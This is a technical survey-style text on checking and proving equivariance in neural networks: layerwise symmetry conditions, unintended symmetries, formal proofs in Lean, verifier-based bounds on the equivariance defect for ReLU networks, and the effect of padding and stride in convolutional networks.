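Swapping the inputs swaps the outputs, so the whole network is equivariant. Suppose a layer-by-layer check has g swap the hidden values too. The first layer maps (1, 0) to (1, 0), but it maps the swapped inputs (0, 1) to (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), so it fails the check. That action on the hidden values is the wrong one. If g instead takes (z₁, z₂) to (½z₂, 2z₁), every layer passes.

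In other networks no hidden action works. Chen and colleagues give the example

s(a, b) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a)

The three arguments add up to zero, so the sum of the positive ones is half the sum of all three absolute values:

s(a, b) = ½(|a| + |b| + |b − a|)

This does not change when a and b swap places or when both change sign. But changing both signs turns the first unit's value from ReLU(a) into ReLU(−a), and no unit in the network computes a positive multiple of ReLU(−a). Since a hidden action can only permute units and rescale them by positive numbers, no choice of hidden action makes the first layer equivariant. Chen and colleagues prove that a layerwise equivariant network of this kind needs six units to compute s, one for each argument and one for its negative. They also show that, for invariant functions and two-layer ReLU networks in general, requiring equivariance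 in every layer at most doubles the number of units needed.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a partial converse in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They call a network's parameters identifiable if any other parameters that compute the same function differ only by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as reordering the units. If an equivariant network's parameters are identifiable, then some choice of group actions on the hidden layers makes every layer equivariant. The theorem also allows for inactive or duplicate units. Earlier work established identifiability for several activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid, but only partial results exist for ReLU. The function s illustrates the difficulty because it also equals ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), whose units are not rescaled copies of the original ones.

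For a tanh network that meets the condition, the only possible hidden actions are permutations combined with sign changes. If a search shows that none of them satisfies the layer equations, the network is not equivariant. The proof does not extend to networks whose layers are already restricted to be permutation equivariant, such as many graph networks.

### Unintended extra symmetries

A network can pass every equivariance check and still have more symmetry than intended. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) gives the example of a network that should be invariant to rotations of two vectors in the plane. Its only inputs are the vectors' squared lengths and their dot product. Both rotation and reflection leave these numbers unchanged, so no choice of weights lets the network distinguish a pair of vectors from its mirror image. Adding the determinant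 of the two vectors as an input removes the extra symmetry, because the determinant changes sign under reflection.

Hume and colleagues find such symmetries in nine areas of research. In one case, a network's predictions should not depend on the units of measurement, so designers often use only ratios and similar combinations in which the units cancel. But a ratio of two changes stays the same if both changes reverse sign, so the network cannot distinguish a series of rises from the corresponding series of falls. In a test on forecasting atmospheric carbon dioxide, adding features that record the sign raised accuracy by 23.6 percentage points.

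They define the symmetries of an architecture as all pairs of input and output transformations that satisfy the equivariance equation for every setting of the weights. Symmetries of the parts compose into symmetries of the whole, by the same reasoning as the induction above, but the whole may have others. In their counterexample, the first part reorders three numbers by a permutation π, and the last part undoes it. The whole always returns its input, so it is equivariant to all six permutations. A symmetry of the first part alone that applies the same permutation to input and output would have to commute with every possible π, and only the identity does.

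Finding all the symmetries of an architecture is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, a problem with no known efficient general algorithm. This is because a single linear layer can encode a graph, with one weight shared by every node's own value, a second by all pairs of nodes joined by an edge, and a third by all other pairs. A permutation of the nodes satisfies the layer equation for all weights exactly when it leaves the edges unchanged. If one layer encodes two connected graphs side by side, it has a symmetry that moves the first graph onto the second exactly when the two are the same up to relabelling. A list of generators for the layer's symmetries would therefore be enough to decide whether the graphs match. Checking one proposed symmetry is still easy, because it takes a single matrix equation.

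The symmetries of the parts do give all the symmetries of the whole under certain conditions. The designer must be able to set the weights of each part independently, which the counterexample violates because both ends use the same π. All symmetries of the whole must come from one group that acts on every layer. Two further conditions involve the settings of each layer that are equivariant to this group:

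- For any two different inputs to a layer, at least one of these settings gives different outputs.
- The earlier layers, in these settings, produce enough different hidden values that a symmetry which holds on those values must hold on all hidden values.

Hume and colleagues use this theorem to calculate the symmetries of convolutional networks exactly. On a ring, the answer depends on the differences between the offsets that the kernel covers. Suppose these differences generate a group of d shifts on a ring of n pixels. The pixels then fall into k = n/d sets that never interact, and the network has dᵏ · k! symmetries among the permutations of the pixels. For a ring of six pixels:

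| Kernel covers | d | k | Symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pixel and both neighbours | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| The pixel and the one two places to the right | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| The pixel only | 1 | 6 | 720 |

The first network's only symmetries are the six shifts its designer intended. In the second, odd and even pixels never mix, so shifting the odd pixels by two places while leaving the even ones alone is also a symmetry. Adding layers with the same offsets does not change the number of symmetries in either network. The result holds for ReLU, tanh and most other common activation functions.

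### Machine-checked proofs

Published proofs about symmetry can contain mistakes. Hume and colleagues report an apparent flaw in a 2017 argument by Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos, who claimed to have found all the symmetries of a similar type of layer. A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle reduces this risk because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules.

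*Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (Sadek and Yilmaz, 2026) uses Lean to prove a symmetry of attention pooling, a common component that combines a variable number of items, such as the tiles of a tissue slide, into a weighted average. Software usually adds dummy rows so that all the collections in a batch have the same length. The result should not depend on the order of the items or the number of dummy rows. Setting the dummy features to zero is a common shortcut, but the result still depends on the number of dummy rows. For example, two items with values 2 and 6 and equal weights should average 4. If two zeroed dummy rows are added with the same weight, the total is still 8 but the divisor is now 4, so the result is 2.

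In Sadek and Yilmaz's definition, dummy rows have zero weight in both the sum and the divisor, and a collection with no real items gives zero. The proof is short because reordering the terms of a finite sum, or dropping those with zero weight, does not change the sum. The proof holds for any number of rows and features, and for any scoring function that depends on one item at a time.

They also connect the theorem to a program written in JAX, a numerical library. JAX converts the program into a list of basic operations, the tool jax-lean translates the list into Lean, and Lean checks that the translated program matches the definition. They did this for collections of three rows and of five rows, with two features per row. Any other size needs a new conversion and check, which a script can produce.

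Hoyos and colleagues also used Lean to verify some of their results on tensor algebras with built-in symmetry. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks in Lean more broadly and cites Coq work on piecewise affine activation functions and Isabelle work on classifiers.

Another approach is to make the programming language or library reject layers that break the symmetry. In e3nn, a library for networks that respect rotations, each feature has a label that specifies how it rotates, and the library builds only layers compatible with these labels. *Position* (2024), a paper that applies category theory to network design, presents fully type-safe networks as a future prospect. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) compiles architectures from specifications in type theory.

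Labels and types do not help if the user specifies the wrong transformation. When every coordinate of space changes sign, a displacement reverses but a magnetic moment does not. Hume and colleagues found two published architectures that treat magnetic moments as ordinary vectors. The predictions of such a network can transform incorrectly even when every layer satisfies its equation.

### From the proof to the running code

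A proof about an architecture applies to a running program only if the program computes what the proof describes. Sadek and Yilmaz say their proof assumes that JAX produces the right list of operations and that jax-lean imports it faithfully. The proof does not cover the compiler that turns the operations into machine code. It also does not cover the version of the program suited to practical use, which rescales the weights to keep large exponentials from overflowing. They tested this version only numerically.

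The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so even a sum of three numbers is not exactly invariant to their order. Rounding can also hide a violation. Some programs suppress dummy rows by setting their scores to −10⁹. In exact arithmetic these rows keep a tiny positive weight, so the invariance fails, but in 32-bit arithmetic the weight rounds to zero and the program gives the right answer.

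Rounding errors are usually harmless in a single run, but they can grow when a program applies a model thousands of times. Hoyos and colleagues show that symmetry violations can grow exponentially in unstable simulations, where higher precision only delays the loss of symmetry.

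## Bounding the equivariance defect over all inputs

A layer-by-layer proof does not help when a network has learned its symmetry only approximately, and it can fail even when the whole network is exactly equivariant. In such cases, a checker has to treat the network as a single function F and find the maximum size of the defect H(x) = F(Tx) − T′F(x) over a domain D. For ReLU networks, a computer can in principle find this maximum exactly because H, like F, is piecewise linear.

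### Two copies of one network

Suppose F is piecewise linear and T and T′ are affine, as they are for swaps, shifts and quarter-turns. Then T′F(x) is affine in x while x stays in one cell of F, and F(Tx) is affine while Tx stays in one cell. H is therefore affine on each region where both conditions hold. These regions have flat boundaries because T is affine, and there are at most N² of them if F has N cells.

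To check H with ordinary verification software, we can build a larger network from two copies of F with the same weights. A linear layer before the first copy applies T, a linear layer after the second copy applies T′, and a final linear layer subtracts one result from the other. The larger network takes x as its input and returns H(x). Approximate equivariance then means that each output lies between −ε and ε for every x in D. If D is a box, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this has the same form as the robustness questions that most verifiers handle.

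A verifier usually searches for a violation, which for a network with m outputs is an x in D that satisfies at least one of the 2m inequalities Hᵢ(x) > ε and Hᵢ(x) < −ε. If it proves that no such x exists, the network is equivariant to within ε on all of D. For a class-level claim, the verifier instead searches for an x at which the two copies give the highest score to different classes.

### Why separate bounds are too loose

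Consider a network with two inputs and two outputs,

F(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b), ReLU(1.1b − a))

on the square where a and b lie between 0 and 1, and let T and T′ both swap coordinates. If the weight 1.1 were exactly 1, F would be exactly equivariant. The defect is

H(a, b) = (ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(1.1b − a), ReLU(1.1a − b) − ReLU(a − b))

The simplest way to bound H is to bound each ReLU term separately. In the first coordinate, ReLU(b − a) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(1.1b − a) lies between 0 and 1.1, so their difference lies between −1.1 and 1. By the same reasoning, the second coordinate lies between −1 and 1.1. This method therefore shows only that the defect is at most 1.1, which already follows from the fact that F's outputs never exceed 1.1.

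No input comes close to this bound. A first coordinate of −1.1 would need ReLU(1.1b − a) = 1.1, which happens only at a = 0 and b = 1, but it would also need ReLU(b − a) = 0, which requires b ≤ a. The bound is loose because bounding the two copies separately ignores the fact that they receive the same input.

Cutting the square into smaller squares tightens the bound, but slowly. On a square of side h along the top edge, where b reaches 1, separate bounds can overstate the defect by 2h. To prove a tolerance of 0.15 on a uniform grid, h must be at most 0.025, which takes 1,600 squares. Such a grid is infeasible for an image, which has thousands of inputs.

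### Guarded cells and branch and bound

Duan and colleagues split the domain along the network's own boundaries instead. They describe each cell by a list of guards, which are linear inequalities such as a − b ≤ 0. A shared library stores each guard once, even if its boundary occurs in both copies of the network. The search begins with one cell, the whole domain D.

On each cell, simple rules give a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network:

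- For an affine function, linear programming finds the minimum and maximum over the cell.
- For a sum, the method adds the lower bounds and adds the upper bounds.
- For a multiple, it multiplies both bounds, and exchanges them if the factor is negative.
- For a maximum, such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), it takes the larger of the lower bounds and the larger of the upper bounds.

The quantity of interest is g(x) = ε − maxᵢ |Hᵢ(x)|, which is negative exactly where the defect exceeds the tolerance. The search then repeats the following steps:

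1. Choose the cell where the bounds on g are furthest apart.
2. If the lower bound is at least 0, the tolerance holds throughout the cell. Add the cell to the certificate and remove it from the search.
3. If some point in the cell has g < 0, stop and return that point as a witness.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input z can have either sign in the cell. Split the cell along z = 0, so that the ReLU is simply z on one side and 0 on the other.

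Once the input to every relevant ReLU has a fixed sign throughout a cell, H is affine on that cell. Linear programs that maximise Hᵢ and −Hᵢ for each output i then give the exact largest defect in the cell.

The search ends with one of three verdicts. If no cells remain, the claim is proved, and the certificate lists cells that cover D with a bound for each. If the search finds a witness, the claim is refuted. If it reaches its limit on splits first, the verdict is unknown, and the method reports the cell where the bounds are furthest apart. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and so finitely many sign patterns, a search without this limit must eventually prove or refute the claim.

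Two details in the paper need correcting. Duan and colleagues state that the lower and upper bounds meet on a settled cell, but they define the bounds as the minimum and maximum over the cell, which are equal only if the function is constant there. Each bound is exact in that some input attains it, so step 3 above tests the minimum of g, whereas the printed rule tests its upper bound. In the guard library, the paper makes the first nonzero coefficient of each guard positive by multiplying both sides by −1, but this reverses the inequality. Applied literally, the rule would store a − b ≤ 0 and b − a ≤ 0, the two sides of a split, as the same guard.

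### The swap example in full

The ReLU inputs in H change sign along the lines a = b, a = 1.1b and b = 1.1a, which divide the square into four cells.

| Cell | First coordinate of H | Second coordinate of H | Worst defect | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 1.1a | −0.1b | 0 | 0.1 | (0, 1) |
| a ≤ b ≤ 1.1a | −0.1b | 1.1a − b | 0.1 | (1, 1) |
| b ≤ a ≤ 1.1b | a − 1.1b | 0.1a | 0.1 | (1, 1) |
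| a ≥ 1.1b | 0 | 0.1a | 0.1 | (1, 0) |

The worst defect is therefore exactly 0.1, eleven times smaller than the separate bounds allow.

Branch and bound does not need all four cells to prove a tolerance of 0.15. On the whole square, the lower bound on g is 0.15 − 1.1 = −0.95, so the search has to split. Suppose it splits along a = b. Where a ≤ b, both ReLUs in the first coordinate are active, and the coordinate is

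(b − a) − (1.1b − a) = −0.1b

which lies between −0.1 and 0. In the second coordinate, ReLU(a − b) is 0. The input of the other ReLU, 1.1a − b, is at most 0.1 when a ≤ b, so the coordinate lies between 0 and 0.1 whether or not that ReLU is active. The defect is at most 0.1, and g is at least 0.05. The other half of the square is the mirror image. One split and two cells prove the claim.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the same split leads to a refutation. The linear program that minimises −0.1b where a ≤ b can return the corner (0, 1). Running the network confirms the violation. F(0, 1) is (0, 1.1), which becomes (1.1, 0) after the swap, while F(1, 0) is (1, 0), so the defect is (−0.1, 0).

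Splitting helps because it makes both terms affine, so their coefficients can cancel. Where a ≤ b, subtracting 1.1b − a from b − a gives −0.1b. Without combining the terms before bounding the result, the rule for sums would still allow a defect of 1.1, because b − a ranges from 0 to 1 and 1.1b − a from 0 to 1.1.

Duan and colleagues define this search for equivariance but do not report running it on H. They do report using branch-and-bound to measure how much each hidden channel of a small graph network affects its output.

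### Bounding the difference directly

When the two copies behave almost identically, a checker can track the difference between them at each layer instead of bounding each copy separately. This approach, differential verification, originally compared a network f with a compressed version f′. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the aim as showing that |f(x) − f′(x)| < ε for every input x. If T′ is invertible, equivariance can be stated in the same form, as agreement between F and the network that computes T′⁻¹F(Tx). When T and T′ permute coordinates, this second network is F with the weights of its first and last layers reordered.

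*ReluDiff* (2020) pairs each neuron of one network with a neuron of the other and analyses the two networks in lock-step. Let h₁ and h₂ be the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W₁ and W₂ the layer's weights. The difference between the results is

W₂h₂ − W₁h₁ = W₂(h₂ − h₁) + (W₂ − W₁)h₁

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of unequal weights. A ReLU cannot enlarge the difference between two numbers or reverse its sign, so if the inputs of two paired ReLUs differ by an amount between l and u, their outputs differ by an amount between min(l, 0) and max(u, 0).

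In the swap example, the checker can pair the unit that computes ReLU(b − a) with the one that computes ReLU(1.1b − a). Their inputs differ by 0.1b, which lies between 0 and 0.1, so their outputs differ by at most 0.1. This bound is exact and requires no splits. The checker must choose the right pairs, because pairing the first unit of one copy with the first unit of the other would compare b − a with a − b, which can differ by 2. For a network that is close to layerwise equivariant, the permutation of the hidden units that nearly satisfies the layer equations also gives good pairs.

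Pairing works less well when a symmetry depends on cancellation between unlike units. The function s(a, b) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a) does not change when both inputs reverse sign, so its true defect is 0. But for inputs between −1 and 1, adding up the intervals for the three pairs gives a bound of 3, even with the best pairing.

ReluDiff also splits input ranges when its bounds are too loose, and compares the gradients of the two networks to decide which input to split. *NeuroDiff* (2020) replaces the simple intervals with tighter convex bounds on the difference. It reports running up to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier tool, with up to five times the accuracy. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), the paper that introduced VeryDiff, makes equivalence depend on the network's confidence, which matters for class-level claims.

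### SMT and mixed-integer encodings

Another approach writes the two-copy network as constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. It treats a ReLU with input z and output y as a choice between two cases, z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. It then looks for a combination of cases that satisfies all the constraints, one of which is that the equivariance defect exceeds the tolerance.

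Take the swap example with ε = 0.15, and suppose the first coordinate of H is below −0.15. This means that

ReLU(1.1b − a) − ReLU(b − a) > 0.15

The first ReLU must be active, since the left-hand side would otherwise be at most 0. If the second is active too, the inequality becomes 0.1b > 0.15, which contradicts b ≤ 1. If the second is inactive, then a ≥ b, and 1.1b − a is at most 0.1b, which leads to the same contradiction. The solver would rule out the other three inequalities in the same way and conclude that no violation exists. With ε = 0.05, the case with both ReLUs active requires only b > 0.5, and the solver can return (0, 1).

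The SMT solver Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) and its successor Marabou extend this method with special handling of ReLUs. NeuralSAT adds clause learning, which records any combination of active and inactive ReLUs that leads to a contradiction so that the solver never tries it again.

A mixed-integer encoding represents each choice by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between L < 0 and U > 0, then y = ReLU(z) exactly when

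y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − L(1 − δ), y ≤ Uδ

With δ = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. A solver can then maximise each coordinate of H and of −H. Duan and colleagues take L and U from the current cell and prove that no smaller constants would be valid. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The result is still a valid bound on H, and it is tighter when L and U are closer together.

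In the swap example, this relaxation gives a bound of about 0.58 before any split. This is tighter than 1.1 because the two copies now share the variables a and b, but looser than 0.1 because each ReLU's output can still vary within a triangle around its true graph.

The verifier α,β-CROWN obtains similar bounds without a general linear-programming solver. It bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and propagates these bounds through the network to get a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box it can compute directly. The slope α of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. For −H₁ in the swap example, a slope of 0 gives a bound of 1.1 and a slope of 1 gives 1.0. The best slopes, between about 0.52 and 0.58, again give a bound of 0.58. The verifier finds good slopes by gradient ascent, and if the bound is still too loose, it splits undecided ReLUs, much as Duan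 and colleagues do.

### Stating a property of two runs

Verifiers read properties in a standard format, VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a VNN-LIB query could refer to only one network, so users could not state properties involving several runs without special tools. The usual workaround was to merge copies of the network into one file, but *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) notes that the user then no longer verifies the file they deploy and that the solver cannot share information between the copies.

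Version 2.0, whose release Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* on 14 December 2025, removes this restriction. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe a declaration, "equal-to", which tells the solver that two declared networks are the same model. Bounds that the solver derives for one copy can then help with the other. The query for the swap example with ε = 0.05 is short. Apart from the version line and the limits on X, it reads:

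```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))
(assert (== Z[0] X[1]))
(assert (== Z[1] X[0]))
(assert (or (> (- W[0] Y[1]) 0.05)
            (> (- Y[1] W[0]) 0.05)
            (> (- W[1] Y[0]) 0.05)
            (> (- Y[0] W[1]) 0.05)))
```

The two equations make Z the swapped version of X, and the last assertion requires a defect above 0.05 in some coordinate. If a solver finds values that satisfy every assertion, they are a witness that the tolerance is violated. If it proves that no such values exist, the tolerance holds.

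The solver can treat the network as a function of real numbers, although deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues warn that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the running program. If rounding changes each output of F by at most η, and T′ only permutes outputs, a real-number proof that the defect is at most ε guarantees a defect of at most ε + 2η between the computed outputs. A claim of exact equivariance allows no rounding error, so a proof from the layers is usually better when one is available.

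### How the cost grows

Checking a ReLU network is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange (cited in *Revisiting Differential Verification*) show that a basic version of the problem is NP-complete even for very simple networks. The usual proof turns a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold.

The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the unit

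ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

equals 1 if inputs of 0 and 1 violate the clause, and 0 if they satisfy it. Let V(x) be the sum of these units over all clauses. Let B(x) be the sum of min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) over all inputs, which is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. Now define

p(x) = ReLU(1 − V(x) − B(x))

p equals 1 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, p is 0 everywhere, including at points x with fractional inputs. Rounding each input of x to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause, and that clause's unit equals 1 there. Moving back to x lowers the unit by at most B(x), so V(x) + B(x) is at least 1 and p(x) is 0.

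This becomes a question about symmetry if we add two inputs s and t, each between 0 and 1, and define F(x, s, t) = min(p(x), s). The property to check is that F does not change when s and t are swapped. If the formula has no solution, F is always 0 and therefore exactly invariant. If it has a solution x, then F(x, 1, 0) = 1 and F(x, 0, 1) = 0, so the defect is 1. Even distinguishing exact invariance from a defect of 1 is therefore NP-hard.

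NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many trained networks are much easier to check. Still, the number of cells can grow quickly. If F has n ReLUs, the two copies have 2n, with up to 2²ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, compared with 2ⁿ for one copy. Symmetry reduces this number when the copies share boundaries. If T only permutes the units of an exactly equivariant first layer, the second copy adds no new boundaries from that layer.

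Duan and colleagues prove that after B splits their search has at most B + 1 active cells, and that the number of linear programs grows in proportion to the work done. This limits the computation each split takes, but not the number of splits a proof needs, which can still grow exponentially.

Each transformation also needs its own run, because T is part of the two-copy network. A 32×32 image has 1,023 circular shifts other than the identity. If the domain is closed under these shifts, two runs, one for the one-pixel shift right and one for the one-pixel shift down, are enough to bound the defect for all of them, but the bound grows with the number of steps. The furthest shift, by 16 pixels in each direction, takes 32 one-pixel steps, so a tolerance of ε per step guarantees only a tolerance of 32ε for that shift.

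### What current tools can handle

The annual competition for neural network verifiers is the best public evidence of what they can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also ranks α,β-CROWN first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Marabou was not ranked in either year, so these results don't show what it can currently verify.

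The following tasks from the 2026 competition show the range. Being in the competition does not mean that the tools solved every instance.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Input set | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space | About 90 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states | 116 seconds |
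| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Whole square | About 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | Changes to one image | About 20 minutes |

Tasks that cover a whole domain have only a few input variables, while those on full images cover small changes to a single image. This suggests that today's tools can realistically prove an equivariance tolerance over a whole domain for small controllers, but for image networks only within small boxes around particular images. A shift usually moves an image out of its box, so each shift needs its own run.

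Verification can also be hard on small boxes. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks, and on 14% for the worst network. Bounding an equivariance defect involves two copies of the network, whereas each of these tasks involved only one.

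The competition's format has only recently supported properties of two runs, but the 2025 benchmarks already included one, monotonicity, for networks used in databases. Monotonicity requires a larger input to produce a larger output. In 2026, two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, one on monotonicity and one on networks with the same structure, were available only in the new format, VNN-LIB 2.0. Each had 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance. Neither tests equivariance, but monotonicity is also checked with two linked copies of a network. PyRAT's developers handled the new format with abstract sets that track relations between inputs and networks, which are lost when bounds are computed separately.

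Verifiers can also contain errors, so a "proved" verdict is only as trustworthy as the software. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, exposes false proofs by including hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches. A counterexample is easier to trust than a "proved" verdict because anyone can check it by running the network on it.

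### Attention and other products

The exact method does not cover attention or gated recurrent networks such as LSTMs, because neither is piecewise linear. Both multiply functions of the input, and attention also applies softmax, which involves exponentials and division. Duan and colleagues exclude these components from their guarantees unless a piecewise-linear approximation bounds them from above and below.

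For a product of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, the standard bounds are

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y)

At x = y = ½, the true product is 0.25, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the largest gap between the bounds to a quarter. Repeated splitting can therefore prove that the defect stays within any tolerance strictly above its true maximum. If the tolerance equals that maximum exactly, the search may never end, because the gap never disappears.

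These approximations are riskier when the verifier compares two copies of the network, because it can relax equal terms differently. For example, the function F(x, y) = xy is exactly invariant under swapping x and y. But if the verifier relaxes xy and yx separately, it can assign 0.5 to one and 0 to the other, allowing a defect of 0.5. Recognising that the two products are equal removes this error. Attention layers contain many such products, so keeping the copies linked is even more important there.

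Verification tools exist for transformers and LSTMs, but the tasks remain small. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support transformers, which are built around attention. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and Ladner and colleagues describe further simplifications, including batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Tools must prove within 100 seconds that the predicted class stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* describes DiffRNN, a differential method for LSTMs that uses dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions of real numbers.

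## Padding, stride and the effective domain of a convolutional network

Convolution commutes with shifts on an infinite grid, but on a finite image almost every convolutional network violates F(Tx) = T′F(x) somewhere near the border. A claim of exact equivariance therefore needs an effective domain, which is a set of inputs, output positions or both that the border cannot affect. Its size depends on the network's depth and strides, and for some well-known image classifiers it is empty.

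### What goes wrong on a finite image

A shift pushes pixels out on one side, and filler enters on the other. Summing each run of three neighbouring values in the row (3, 1, 4, 2) gives (8, 7) without padding. If the row shifts one pixel to the right and a 0 enters, the output becomes (4, 8). The 8 has moved one place to the right, as equivariance requires, but the 4 depends on the filler, so it cannot be found by shifting the old output.

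Padding causes equivariance errors even when no pixel leaves the row. Suppose the same row shifts in a circle, to (2, 3, 1, 4), while the layer pads with zeros. The output changes from (4, 8, 7, 6) to (5, 6, 8, 5), but equivariance requires (6, 4, 8, 7), the old output shifted in a circle. The defect is (−1, 2, 0, −2). It arises because the padded zeros stay in place while the row moves, so the output depends on where each pixel sits relative to the border.

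Stride breaks equivariance even on an infinite grid, because it keeps only some positions. In an example from *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 turns the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 3, 5. If the input shifts one step to the left, it becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the output becomes 2, 4, 6, which is not a shift of the original output.

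### Safe output positions

One way to restrict the claim is to allow every input but compare only output positions far enough from the border. Suppose a network has stride 1 and pads each layer so that the output is as wide as the input. Let n be that width and R the network's receptive-field radius, which is the sum of (k − 1)/2 over its layers. Number the positions from 0 to n − 1, and let T shift the image d pixels to the right. At output position u, the equation compares two values:

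- F(Tx)(u), which depends on positions u − R to u + R of the shifted image
- F(x)(u − d), which depends on positions u − d − R to u − d + R of the original image

Both windows contain the same pixels unless one of them reaches filler or padding. Filler occupies the first d positions of the shifted image, so u − R must be at least d. Padding begins at position n, so u + R must be at most n − 1. These two conditions also keep the second window inside the original image. The safe positions therefore run from d + R to n − 1 − R, and their number on each axis is

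n − 2R − |d|

The formula uses |d| because a shift to the left mirrors a shift to the right. Padding in the hidden layers does not break equivariance at safe positions, because R includes the reach of every layer.

Two 3×3 layers have a receptive-field radius of R = 2. On a 32×32 image shifted diagonally by one pixel, this leaves 32 − 4 − 1 = 27 safe positions per axis, or 27 × 27 = 729 of the 1,024 positions (71%). At these positions, equivariance holds exactly for every input, choice of weights and filler value, and proving it requires no search.

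This protects a feature map, but not a prediction computed from the whole map. If global average pooling follows, the average also includes the other 295 positions. For a feature with values between 0 and B, the average can change by at most 295B/1,024, or 29% of the range. A change that large can be enough to alter the predicted class, as happened for some of the shifted CIFAR-10 images that Duan and colleagues tested.

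### Strides and admissible shifts

With strides, R is the sum of the layers' radii, each multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it, as in the receptive-field formula. Let the total stride S be the product of all the strides. With the usual padding of (k − 1)/2 in each layer, output position j is centred on input pixel jS. If the input moves by d = mS pixels, the output should move by m positions. Position j is safe if jS lies between d + R and n − 1 − R, which leaves about (n − 2R − |d|)/S safe positions per axis.

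For example, three layers with kernels of size 3, the first with stride 2, have R = 5 and S = 2. A row of 32 pixels produces 16 outputs. After a shift of two pixels, 10 of the 16 positions (4 to 13) are safe.

A shift is admissible if it is a multiple of the total stride S. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains that, for a single layer of stride s, a shift by t pixels would have to move the output by t/s positions, which is a whole number only if t is a multiple of s. With a total stride of 32, only one in 32 shifts along an axis is admissible, and only one in 1,024 shifts of the plane.

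*Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that, for stride 2, shifting by an odd number of pixels, 2m + 1, has the same effect as shifting by one pixel and then moving the output by m positions. A checker therefore needs to examine only S alignments per axis, rather than every remaining shift.

In a network with branches, every path from input to output must also have the same total stride. Otherwise, output j may depend on pixels around 2j along one path and around j along another, and no single shift realigns both. The paths' receptive fields should also have the same centres. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* shows a misaligned network in which one output depends on six inputs and the next on only five. For aligned networks, the path with the largest receptive field determines R.

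No safe position remains once the receptive field and the shift together are wider than the image. Applying the receptive field formula to the published layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two standard image classifiers, shows how soon this happens. Both have a total stride of 32 and usually take images 224 pixels wide.

| Network | Receptive field | Image width | Safe positions per axis, no shift | After the smallest admissible shift |
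|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3×3 layers | 5 | 32 | 28 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Three 3×3 layers, the first with stride 2 | 11 | 32 | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| VGG-16, convolutional part | 212 | 224 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| ResNet-18, convolutional part | 435 | 224 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

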